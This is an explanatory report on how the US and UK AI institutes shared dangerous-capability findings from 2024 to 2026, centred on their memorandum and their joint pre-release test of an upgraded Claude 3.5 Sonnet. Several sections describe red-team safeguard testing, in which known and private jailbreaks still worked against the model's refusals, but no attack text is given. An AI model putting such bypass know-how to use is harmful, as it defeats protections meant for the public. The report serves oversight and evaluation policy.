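# How the US and UK AI institutes shared dangerous-capability findings, 2024 to 2026

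## The two institutes and the kinds of findings they could share

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a small government institute that tests advanced AI models for abilities that could help cause serious harm. Both governments announced their institutes around the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. On 1 April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on joint testing and information sharing, and late that year the institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. From 2025 there was less public evidence of the cooperation. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that British access returned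 after 17 days.

In this history, "sharing" can mean that one government gives the other a finding in confidence, that either government publishes a finding, or that a developer lets the other country's testers use its model. Each can easily happen without the others. A government that loses access to new models keeps what it learned from the old ones, and a published summary may leave out most of what the governments shared privately.

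### Two small offices with no power to compel

The UK institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it as the UK AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023. A week later, his technology secretary told a House of Lords committee that the institute would turn an existing taskforce into a more permanent body (Donelan, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The government had put an initial £100 million into that taskforce, and it promised to continue the funding for the rest of the decade if the need remained (DSIT, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023).

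Within days, the US Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that its measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would set up a US AI Safety Institute, which would work with the British one. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, promised in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that the two would work "in lockstep".

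Both institutes have since changed their names, the American one twice. On 14 February 2025 the UK institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). DSIT's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied it more closely to the defence and cyber agencies and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech, though the minister insisted that its work would not change. Later in 2025 the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a move away from the word "safety", as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* recounts. By 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The likely cause is a presidential order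 renaming AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) traces the order's effects at NASA in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*.

Britain has the larger institute, though it has no major AI developer of its own. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US institute received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the UK institute's funding at about eight times the US institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times, probably because it counts a government technology loan that raises the US total for the year to about $15 million. Transformer also reports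 that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff.

Neither institute could make a company hand over a model. DSIT wrote at the outset that the UK institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. Its access depended on pledges companies had made to the taskforce. Changing that would take legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, left open the possibility of binding rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. When he set out new plans in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans put no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

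The US institute also works through voluntary agreements, according to its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In July 2026 no statute defined its duties, and Transformer found that nobody in the federal government or the companies was legally required to listen to it. The US government as a whole had stronger powers, and in 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reported that the department's own testing institute was only peripherally involved in that decision.

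The institutes knew about unreleased models only because companies chose to give them access. The developer is a third party to almost every exchange between the two governments, and it can object, set conditions or stop cooperating.

### What the testers measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would help cause serious harm, such as breaking into computers or aiding work on pathogens. A simple one gives the model a set of hacking exercises and counts how many it completes. The UK institute reported in December 2025 that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

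A safeguard test measures how well a model's refusals and filters withstand attempts to bypass them. Testers act as attackers and time how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across a wide range of forbidden requests. Computer Weekly reported that the time the UK institute's testers needed rose from minutes to several hours, though they found some way to bypass every system they tested.

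Capability results and safeguard results need to be read together. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that developers often give the US institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't interfere with measuring capability. A high capability score therefore does not mean that an ordinary user could get the same help from the public product. Strong safeguards, however, offer little protection if someone steals the model and removes them. Neither kind of test ends in a pass or a fail, and DSIT said from the start that the UK institute would not certify any system as safe.

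### From test software to the model itself

Each institute can give the other anything from code that anyone may download to access to an unreleased product. The items below are ordered from least to most sensitive, but only roughly, because a single test question about a pathogen may be more dangerous than a long record of a model failing at routine coding.

| What one institute gives the other | Who a leak could harm | Who owns or controls it |
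|---|---|---|
| Testing software and methods | Hardly anyone; a developer might tune a model to the method | The state whose institute wrote them |
| Private test questions | The testers, who lose a working test; the public, where questions touch on weapons | The state, or the contractor that wrote them for it |
| Headline scores | The developer, above all before release | The state made the measurement, but the developer's terms of access may limit its use |
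| Full transcripts, and the techniques that drew out the best performance | The public, if they contain usable attack steps; the developer; the state whose methods they show | Mixed: the state's prompts and tools, the developer's model outputs |
| Details of how a safeguard failed | The developer and the public, until a fix is in place | The state found the flaw; it lies in the developer's product |
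| Access to the model | The developer, and the public if the model is dangerous | The developer |

The UK institute's main testing framework, Inspect, is open source. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count several other national institutes and independent evaluators among its users, including in the United States. Sharing a tool makes it easier for two institutes to compare results or rerun each other's tests, and it reveals no secrets about any model.

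Test questions are riskier to share, because they work only while they stay private. If they leak into training data, later models may score well because they have memorized the answers. The questions can also reveal which steps in building a weapon a government thinks are hardest, and so most worth guarding. DSIT argued that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because these require access to very sensitive knowledge.

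Headline scores seem natural to exchange because they are short and a government can act on them, but they are easy to misread on their own. A model that succeeds at each of a set of hacking tasks on one attempt in ten scores 10% on single attempts. Its pass@10, the share of tasks it solves at least once in ten attempts, would be about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). The UK institute also warned in July 2026 that tests on a small computing budget can understate what a model can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). To judge whether a score is worrying, an ally therefore needs to know the number of attempts and the computing budget behind it.

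To interpret a score, the receiving institute needs the transcripts, which are the full record of what the model did, along with the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget behind its best performance. Evaluators call the work of getting that performance "elicitation". The transcripts let a second team see whether a model failed because the task was beyond it or because the first team set the model up badly. They may also contain a working attack, written out step by step. The main difficulty in sharing such findings is that the more useful they are, the more sensitive they are.

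Details of a safeguard failure become less dangerous over time. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan described the UK institute's work with developers as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them before systems come into wide use. Until a flaw is fixed, a description of it is close to a set of instructions for exploiting it. After that, the description is mostly of interest to researchers, unless the same method works on another company's model.

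Access differs from everything else in the table because only the developer, not an institute, can properly grant it. A government can encourage the developer, stay out of the way or, as reportedly happened in September 2026, ask it to wait. Access also makes much of the rest less necessary, because a country whose testers can use the model can produce its own scores, transcripts and jailbreaks rather than depend on what an ally chooses to share.

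### Reasons for secrecy

Some results could teach an attacker, and others could reveal what a state fears or can do. For example, a test built around one class of software flaw suggests that the people who built it know how to exploit that flaw. A security-sensitive finding is a result or detail whose disclosure could help an attacker or a rival state in either of these ways. Findings can also be commercially sensitive, since an evaluation of an unreleased model reveals information to competitors and investors about a product its maker has not announced.

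These reasons carry different weight between allies. The danger of teaching an attacker is a strong argument against publishing a finding but a weak one against telling an ally who can keep it secret. A government may still hide its own abilities and worries from an ally. Commercial confidentiality can also prevent sharing, because even governments that trust each other completely may lack the right to pass on what a company showed to one of them. DSIT noted in 2023 that competition law and concerns over intellectual property limit what firms tell one another, and proposed the UK institute as a trusted intermediary. It said the institute would share results with other countries where this was safe, secure and appropriate.

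### The part of the exchange that nobody outside can see

Most of the testing leaves no detailed public record. By January 2026 the UK institute had published detailed evaluations of two models and tested 22 others without naming them, according to Raconteur. The two were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. In its annual report that July, DSIT (2026) put the total at more than 30 models. Strict non-disclosure agreements bind the institute's staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Edwards reported that the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that its agreements allow testing in classified settings. In June the White House told the US institute to stop publishing its assessments. It continued testing internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

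This makes simple counts unreliable. Transformer observed that the safety documents OpenAI issued with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic issued with Mythos and Fable credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American one with none, and took this as a sign that the British were better at the work. That may be right, given the difference in staff, but the same pattern would appear if the Americans had found just as much and reported it through classified channels.

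The same caution applies to findings passed between the governments. The AI Security Institute's home page lists sharing findings with allies among its tasks. This is evidence that the UK institute intends to share findings, and perhaps that it has a channel for doing so, but it does not show what was shared. Outsiders have only what the institutes published, what officials and companies admitted, and what reached the press. A year without a joint report may mean that the exchange stopped or that it continued less visibly.

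Even with that limit, the pair is a useful test. The two states have exchanged intelligence for decades. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan, asked in October 2026 about access to American models, spoke of a long-standing relationship built on trust. The institutes, however, are young civilian offices and did not automatically inherit the habits of the intelligence services. If an obstacle held up sharing between these two, it will probably be at least as serious between states that trust each other less. Their successes are a poorer guide, because they may have depended on a friendship that few other pairs have.

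## The April 2024 memorandum and its first use

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed the memorandum in Washington on 1 April 2024. It fulfilled a commitment that Raimondo said she had made at the Bletchley summit five months earlier (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). The American institute had yet to begin its work, according to the Financial Times' *US, UK ink AI pact modeled on intel sharing agreements* (2024), while the British one had already hired researchers to test released and unreleased models. Donelan told TIME that the deal would let the Americans "lean on us a little bit" while they set up their institute.

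The Financial Times also reported that the governments had modelled the partnership on the one between GCHQ and the National Security Agency, their signals-intelligence agencies. The published terms are much looser than that comparison suggests.

### A summary without the full text

The day after the signing, the British government published *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), a short note summarizing "key elements" of the memorandum. In January 2026, the government's page for the memorandum still contained only that note and listed no updates since its publication. The full text does not appear to be public.

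American law offers a way to obtain the memorandum's text. Since 2022 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the secretary of state to send Congress the texts of certain non-binding instruments, and the State Department must publish them within 120 days of their taking effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), an instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. The State Department weighs factors such as the instrument's importance to relations with another country and the public's interest in it, both of which arguably favor including the AI memorandum. The law exempts instruments that rest on the powers of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, but the commerce secretary signed this one.

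If the State Department decided that the memorandum qualified, the text should be in its monthly reports, which by March 2026 covered October 2023 to October 2025. If it decided otherwise, the chair or the senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee can still make the law apply to the memorandum by writing to the secretary of state. According to the Congressional Research Service, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee did this in April 2025 for US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining deported people, and the department then submitted the text.

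The note's wording suggests that the 2024 memorandum has no legal force. The institutes "intend to" do each thing on the list, and the words "shall" and "must" do not appear. The two governments were more explicit in a broader technology memorandum of September 2025, published in full as the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and its British counterpart. The 2025 memorandum creates no legally binding obligations, commits neither side to spend money, and provides for yearly talks on progress. Either government can leave by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if the two cannot agree on a date. The 2024 memorandum may have similar clauses, but the published note contains none.

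### What the institutes intended to do

The first item on the list is a shared approach to model evaluations, covering methods, infrastructure and processes. Without one, the institutes could not reliably compare scores from tests that allowed different numbers of attempts or different amounts of computing power. Donelan told MPs in a written statement on 16 April that the institutes were already aligning their scientific approaches (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

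The institutes also intended to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which they could do without asking a developer for early access. In October 2024 they went further and tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to NIST.

Joint research was meant to add to international knowledge of the most advanced models and bring the two countries' policies closer. Scientists normally publish such work, so it is a poor measure of how much the governments trusted each other with secrets. The commitment on staff was even weaker, since the institutes intended only to "explore" exchanges.

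The memorandum states that the institutes intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities". The US Department of Commerce was more specific in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, promising that the countries would share vital information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. Findings about dangerous capabilities therefore fall within the memorandum's scope. The published terms do not specify how much detail a finding should include, or whether "information" means a score, a transcript or a conversation.

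The British note does not mention access to models, but the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, a one-sentence notice, described an agreement to "share model access". The unpublished text may contain a clause on this, or the notice may have been loosely worded. Either way, only a developer can properly grant access, so the governments could at most promise to help each other ask for it.

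They also agreed to seek similar partnerships with other countries and to work on international standards for safety testing. Britain later signed a memorandum with Australia. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) again gives only an outline of the agreement.

### Law, regulation and contract

The promise to share information applies only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", each of which can block the sharing of a different kind of finding.

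Britain's Official Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose certain defence and intelligence information without authority, and US secrecy laws impose similar restrictions. The Financial Times reported that the UK institute's early cyber testing drew on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. A detailed cyber result could therefore reveal something that an intelligence agency wanted to protect. The US Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information unless the law authorizes it. Such information could include test results for an unannounced product.

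Regulations are the detailed rules that departments make under such laws. Export controls are a likely obstacle. US rules treat the release of controlled technical data to a foreign national as an export, even if it happens in Washington, and the release may need a licence. Working attack code is much more likely to raise this problem than a headline score. The governments still have control under these laws and regulations, because officials can authorize a disclosure or issue a licence, and a government can try to change a rule it finds too strict.

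Developers give access voluntarily, so they can make confidentiality a condition and gain a say in what the two governments share. If a developer's contract bars the UK institute from showing test results to anyone else, British officials must ask the company before warning the US government about a result. If the company refuses, the memorandum gives them no way to override it, because the commitment to share makes an exception for contracts.

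A developer may have good reasons to refuse to let the institutes share its results. Each additional reader increases the risk of a leak before launch, and the US government can restrict the company's exports. Even when its contract permits sharing, a developer can influence what is shared because it can withhold its next model. But a developer may also want the institutes to share results so that it doesn't have to repeat the same tests.

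The contracts do not appear to be public, so it is unclear how tightly they restrict the institutes or whether they make exceptions for urgent threats. A later agreement with OpenAI, the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, raises the possibility of a new programme for sharing technical information. It is voluntary and does not affect any binding agreements between the two parties, so a published memorandum alone does not show what British officials may tell an ally.

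Legislation could have reduced the developers' control. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then the Labour opposition's technology spokesman, repeatedly said that a Labour government would require companies by law to share their safety-test results with it. Under such a law, Parliament could also have decided which allies might see those results. Donelan told TIME that it would be wrong to rush to legislate. Labour took office that July, but more than two years later British testers still depended on voluntary access.

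### What the published terms leave out

The memorandum creates no duty to share any particular finding. It states only a general intention to share information, so if one institute found that a model could help design a weapon and didn't tell the other, it would be hard to show a breach. It also sets no deadline, although a warning about an unreleased model can affect the decision to launch only if it arrives before the launch.

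The note also has no arrangements for classified findings, such as common markings or an agreed secure channel. Older security agreements between the two countries may fill part of this gap, but the institutes would still need cleared staff and suitable computer systems to use them. The note has no procedure for disputes either, so an institute that suspected the other of withholding something could only raise it with its counterpart or with ministers.

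The published terms do not settle whether one government may pass the other's findings to a third. This matters more as each government signs more partnerships, which both had promised to do. If the US sends the UK a description of an unfixed flaw, it will want to know whether the UK may share it with Australia.

The intelligence partnership that supposedly served as the model has stricter rules on several of these points. The 1946 British-American agreement on signals intelligence, which both governments released in 2010, makes exchange the default and requires both sides to agree to exceptions. It also restricts what either side may give to third parties. The full AI memorandum may contain comparable rules, but neither government mentioned any when announcing the deal, although ministers were keen to show that it had substance. Donelan told TIME that the deal "puts meat on the bones" of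 the cooperation announced the previous November.

Because the memorandum was loose, the governments could sign it while one institute was still being set up, and it took effect at once. Its first known use came less than three months later.

### The first known transfer, June 2024

Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, a safety document Anthropic issued with the model, disclosed that the UK institute had tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with the US institute under the memorandum. Anthropic's launch announcement gave the same account, as Silicon UK's *Anthropic Launches Newest AI Model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called the disclosure of British pre-release testing "a rare move".

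This is good evidence that the results were shared, since Anthropic knew about the testing first-hand and had little reason to invent the exchange. Anthropic also described the sharing as complete on the day the model launched, so the US institute had the British results by then. It was learning about an unreleased Anthropic model from the UK institute two months before it announced its own access agreement with Anthropic.

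What the UK institute sent is unknown. Anthropic described its own tests, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber attacks and the ability to act autonomously, but it did not give the UK institute's results or list the subjects that institute had tested. The US institute may have received a page of headline scores or a full set of transcripts. There is also no public account of whether it replied, reran any of the tests or used the results.

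The results may also have been limited by the testers' access to the model. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post published on launch day, Stein-Perlman (2024) argued that the UK institute probably had only the shallowest kind of access. He reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access, and he noted that it described its techniques for getting round the model's refusals as internal. If he was right, the British testers may have missed dangerous abilities that later users could draw out with more time and better methods. Anthropic acknowledged that refusals can make a capability test underestimate a model. But Stein-Perlman's argument rests mostly on what Anthropic left out, and a company can omit details of a government's testing to keep them confidential.

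The transfer was also an easy case. Anthropic concluded that the model had not exceeded its safety thresholds and did not pose a risk of catastrophic harm. The company itself publicized the transfer, so it presumably had no objection. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how the three parties would have handled an alarming result, or one the developer wanted to keep private.

### The American agreements of August 2024

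On 29 August 2024, NIST, the US institute's parent agency, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute had signed separate memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after release. The agreements also provided for joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks, and on reducing those risks.

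NIST mentioned Britain once in the announcement, saying that the US institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements "in close collaboration with its partners" at the UK institute. The two institutes would need to discuss at least some of their findings to do that, and NIST probably would not have announced the plan if the companies had objected. But NIST described it as something the US institute intended to do and did not say whether either agreement contained a term about Britain. The announcement did not give British testers access to a model or set rules for sharing confidential results with them.

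The agreements made the institutes' access to models less unequal. The British institute already had voluntary commitments from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta to open their latest models for review, according to the Financial Times. Now the American institute could also get early access, so the two could examine the same unreleased model at the same time and compare their findings. The American institute therefore needed British results less than it had in June. Joint work also involved two sets of terms with the same developer, and a restriction in either could limit what the institutes told each other.

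### No confirmed exchange of staff

Staff exchanges were more prominent in the publicity than in the published terms. The US Department of Commerce put "expert personnel exchanges" in the subheading of its press release, and the Financial Times reported that the deal would enable secondments, in which one institute lends researchers to the other. The AI Safety Institute referred to "expert talent transfers". The British note mentioned only exploring such exchanges.

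No secondment between the two institutes appears in the public record. In the technology memorandum that the White House published in September 2025, more than 17 months after the signing, the governments again said they intended to exchange talent between the institutes. This suggests that exchanges had not become routine, though a few may have happened unannounced.

Two other developments could be mistaken for staff exchanges. In 2024 the UK institute announced an office in San Francisco, its first abroad. TechRadar's *UK AI Safety Institute to open new US office* reported that the institute would recruit a technical team there under a research director. The office brought British government testers closer to the AI companies but did not place them inside the US institute. In the October joint test, staff from both institutes worked on the same model, but NIST described them as staff of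 their own institutes and mentioned no secondments.

Secondments could have passed on skill in elicitation, which is hard to convey on paper but which a visiting researcher can learn by working alongside people who do it. The visitor would also see sensitive results, so the host institute might need to arrange a security clearance and might also need the developer's permission.

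## The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024

The two institutes ran their first joint test in the weeks before 22 October 2024, when Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the original version, in June, the US institute had only received the UK institute's results. This time staff at both institutes could use the unreleased model. On 19 November the institutes published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a 47-page technical report.

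US AISI and UK AISI explain in the technical report that each "ran independent tests" and that they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. Each institute chose its own tasks, scored them and wrote up its own results. "Joint" therefore meant testing the same model in the same period and publishing together. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the testing "parallel" and put "joint" in quotation marks.

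### How the institutes ran the test

Staff began with trial runs on a development set, practice tasks that did not count towards the final scores. They checked the results by hand for problems that made the model seem weaker than it was, such as a confusing prompt or a faulty tool. They then adjusted the prompts and the software environment, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and drafted their findings. The institutes used the same procedure that December for their second joint test, on OpenAI's o1.

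Testers need separate practice tasks because tuning prompts on the scored tasks can make a model look more capable than it is, as UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out. The separation was not perfect in this test. Staff found and fixed a few bugs in the scored tasks only after the full run. The British cyber testers also later accepted answers that the model had found but submitted in the wrong format.

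The institutes did not publish when they had access to the model. The US institute had signed its agreement with Anthropic on 29 August, so it probably had the model for less than eight weeks. According to UK AISI, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, while the most thorough testing by human experts can take several weeks. To save time, UK AISI designs its experiments and drafts its report before it receives the model. Both institutes warned that users with more time would probably find better ways to use the upgraded Sonnet and bypass its safeguards.

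In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, able to take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. The testing software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it in a sealed environment and added the output to the next prompt. This continued until the model finished or reached a limit, which was 100 messages in the US cyber tests. Both institutes used this basic design, and the US institute rebuilt its cyber and AI-development tests to run on Inspect, the British open-source framework. They tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, so the OpenAI models they ran for comparison may have done worse than they could have.

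Anthropic received the institutes' initial findings before the launch. Its *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded model confirmed that both institutes had tested it but gave none of their results. Anthropic reported better performance in every risk area it had tested itself, and judged that the model did not yet need ASL-3 safeguards, the next level of protection in its safety policy. There is no public evidence that the institutes' findings changed the model or the launch date. The institutes wrote that nobody should read their results as a sign that the model was safe to release.

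The initial findings may also have been incomplete. UK AISI wrote in *Early lessons* that it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might be relevant to national security, and that it did not want to reveal its full methods to them. Some British results could therefore have gone to other parts of the British government but not to Anthropic.

### Opposite cyber results, one task apart

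Both institutes tested hacking skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. The UK institute used 47 tasks. Its staff and outside experts had written 32 of them privately, and the other 15 came from a public competition. Expert reviewers rated each task by the skill it required. The lowest level, "technical non-expert", describes someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "cybersecurity apprentice" means one to three years of professional experience. The US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions.

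Each model had ten attempts at every task, and both institutes reported pass@10. The task counts below are derived from their published percentages and per-task results.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | June Sonnet | o1-preview | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 29 non-expert tasks, pass@10 | 90% (26 tasks) | 82% (24) | Not run | 52% (15) |
| UK, 14 apprentice tasks, pass@10 | 36% (5) | 29% (4) | Not run | 0% |
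| US, 40 Cybench tasks, pass@10 | 32.5% (13) | 35% (14) | 35% (14) | 30% (12) |
| US, 40 Cybench tasks, single attempts | 26.5% | 25.3% | 25.8% | 19.0% |

The upgraded model solved five of the British apprentice tasks and its predecessor, the June version, solved four, so its apparent improvement of about a quarter is a difference of one task. On the American tasks it solved 13 and the best of the other models solved 14, so it seems slightly worse, again by one task.

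The American difference is even weaker than that. The June Sonnet and o1-preview each solved one challenge that the upgraded model never solved, but in only one of ten attempts. If either had failed on that attempt, it would have tied with the upgraded model. The upgraded model had the highest single-attempt average of the four.

The institutes measured their uncertainty with the standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary if the testers had picked different tasks of the same kind. For a score p on n tasks that a model either solves or fails, it is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/n. That is about 13 percentage points for a score of 36% on 14 tasks, and about 7 points for 32.5% on 40. The models' scores differed by 7 and 2.5 points respectively, well below the standard error of a single score in both cases.

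If the two models' results were independent, a tester would need about 340 apprentice-level tasks before a gap of 7 points was twice its standard error. The institutes gave both models the same tasks, which can reduce that number, but 14 tasks could still only have revealed a very large change in ability.

The British and American results are therefore both consistent with the upgraded model having about the same hacking ability as the June version. The clearest sign of improvement came from the 17 easiest British tasks on exploiting software flaws. The upgraded model solved 14 of them and its predecessor solved 10. The UK institute described this as a better performance, but the difference is only four tasks.

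The two institutes also meant different things by "best reference model." The UK institute used only the June Sonnet and GPT-4o as reference models in its cyber tests, and the June Sonnet was always the better of the two. The US institute also used o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September. The institutes' summary lists all three models together without mentioning that the UK cyber tests left out o1-preview. The published results don't show how o1-preview would have done on the UK institute's private tasks.

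The summary also left out the number of attempts used for the American score, so a reader could have taken 32.5% as the success rate on a single try. The institutes did warn in the summary that smaller differences might fall within the margins of error.

Neither set of results was alarming at the time. All the models failed the three British tasks that reviewers had rated at practitioner level or above, and none solved any of the 16 American challenges that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes. British experts also worked through some failed tasks with the model to see how much help it needed. On one of the hardest tasks, it consistently found two of three flaws but could not finish the main part of the attack even with hints.

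Tests like these have quickly become outdated. By July 2026, static tests no longer captured how the most advanced systems behave in realistic settings, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

### American biology results and unpublished British ones

The US institute tested the model's biology skills on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. It used five of the eight question groups, a total of 1,166 questions on DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, and figures and tables from research papers. LAB-Bench also reports how PhD-level biologists did on the questions, which gave the US testers a human standard for comparison.

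The upgraded model did clearly worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, and about as well as them on tables. It did slightly better than them on sequences, but only when it could write and run Python code with standard biology software. Earlier evaluations had often tested models without such tools, although real users have them. The US institute found that the tools made no clear difference on the cloning questions, but there were only 33 of these.

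These results provide little evidence about weapons risk. The US institute noted that its biology tests covered only practical research skills, not the model's knowledge of biological weapons or its ability to help with plainly dangerous work. It also wrote that a multiple-choice test becomes less informative once a model matches the experts, because the tester then needs to know whether the model can help a person succeed in a real laboratory.

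The UK institute also tested the model's biology skills, but wrote that it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". It gave no reason. This appears to be the first time it openly withheld biology findings about a named model.

The decision fits a policy that the institute had announced before the US–UK memorandum. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, published in February 2024, UK AISI said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests. It planned to publish only some of its results and to restrict proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. British biology findings on an unreleased product could fall under all three restrictions.

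But the UK institute does publish some such findings. In May 2024 it published results on the chemical and biological abilities of five leading models. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reported that it identified the models only by colours such as red and purple. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which came out more than a year after the Sonnet test, again included biology results, this time as overall trends, and left out the details of the institute's most dangerous tasks. The institute seems to have been more willing to tell the public what AI models in general could do in biology than what a particular product could do.

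Anthropic's terms of access may also have prevented publication, the British testers may not have finished their checks, or the results may have been worrying. According to UK AISI, models began to outperform PhD-level biologists on its private, open-ended questions in early 2024, and the first models able to write workable laboratory protocols appeared late that year. The institute did not identify those models, so Sonnet may not have been among them. Still, the findings suggest that the American multiple-choice results may have made the model look less skilled at biology to the public than the British tests did to the government.

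### Software and AI development

Both institutes also tested whether the model could write software and improve other AI models. These skills could speed up AI research and help someone build a specialized system for causing harm, even if the general model refused to help directly.

The US institute used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which the model tries to make another machine-learning system faster or more accurate. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% on a scale where 0% means no improvement and 100% matches the best human result. The institute reported a score of 48% for the best reference model, the June Sonnet, but gave 46% in its detailed results. It did not consider the difference between the two Sonnet versions statistically significant.

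In the UK institute's tests, the upgraded model succeeded on 66% of software-engineering tasks, against 64% for the June version. Its lead was larger on general reasoning, where it scored 47% against 35% for GPT-4o. The institute said that it had not run every task the intended number of times and that it might have recorded some technical faults as failures by the model.

### Known attacks on the safeguards still worked

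Both institutes used public and private jailbreaks to try to get the model to answer harmful requests. Both found that known attacks still worked. Some attacks used on the June version also worked unchanged on the upgraded one. The UK institute concluded that the safeguards it tested would not reliably stop a determined attacker. The institutes added that this was consistent with earlier research on other companies' systems.

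The tests covered only the safeguards built into the model, not the measures a developer can take outside it to prevent misuse. The institutes noted that companies and countries differ over which requests a model should refuse, and that the United States and the United Kingdom are not fully aligned on this.

The US institute used another AI model to grade the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. To check the grader, institute staff scored 50 answers by hand. The grader gave the same score on 32 of them and was within one point on 47. But staff had adjusted the grader using those same 50 answers, so it may have agreed with them less often on new ones.

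The US institute graded answers with a non-public "helpful-only" version of the upgraded Sonnet, which does not refuse requests, because an ordinary model might have refused to grade the most harmful answers. Anthropic had therefore given the American testers more than the version it was about to sell. Stein-Perlman had argued in the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that British testers probably got only shallow access in June. UK AISI considers helpful-only access important for measuring what a model can do, but it is unclear whether the British testers had it in October, or whether either institute used it in the capability tests.

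### What the institutes published and what they kept back

The institutes published the most detail about public benchmarks. They summarized or kept back material that was private or could help an attacker.

| Area | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Scores on five groups of public questions | Nothing |
| Cyber | The success rate on each of 40 public challenges | Scores by skill and difficulty, with short descriptions of some tasks |
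| Software and AI development | The score on each of nine public tasks | The score on each group of tasks, some of them public |
| Safeguards | Attack scores and the full grading instructions, but not the attacks' identities | Attack success rates, but not the attacks' identities |

All the capability tests that the US institute reported came from public benchmarks, so it revealed little by publishing the results in full. If it ran private tests of its own, it did not mention them. The UK institute had private cyber tasks to protect and still published its overall scores on them, so the fuller US results do not show that the US institute was more open.

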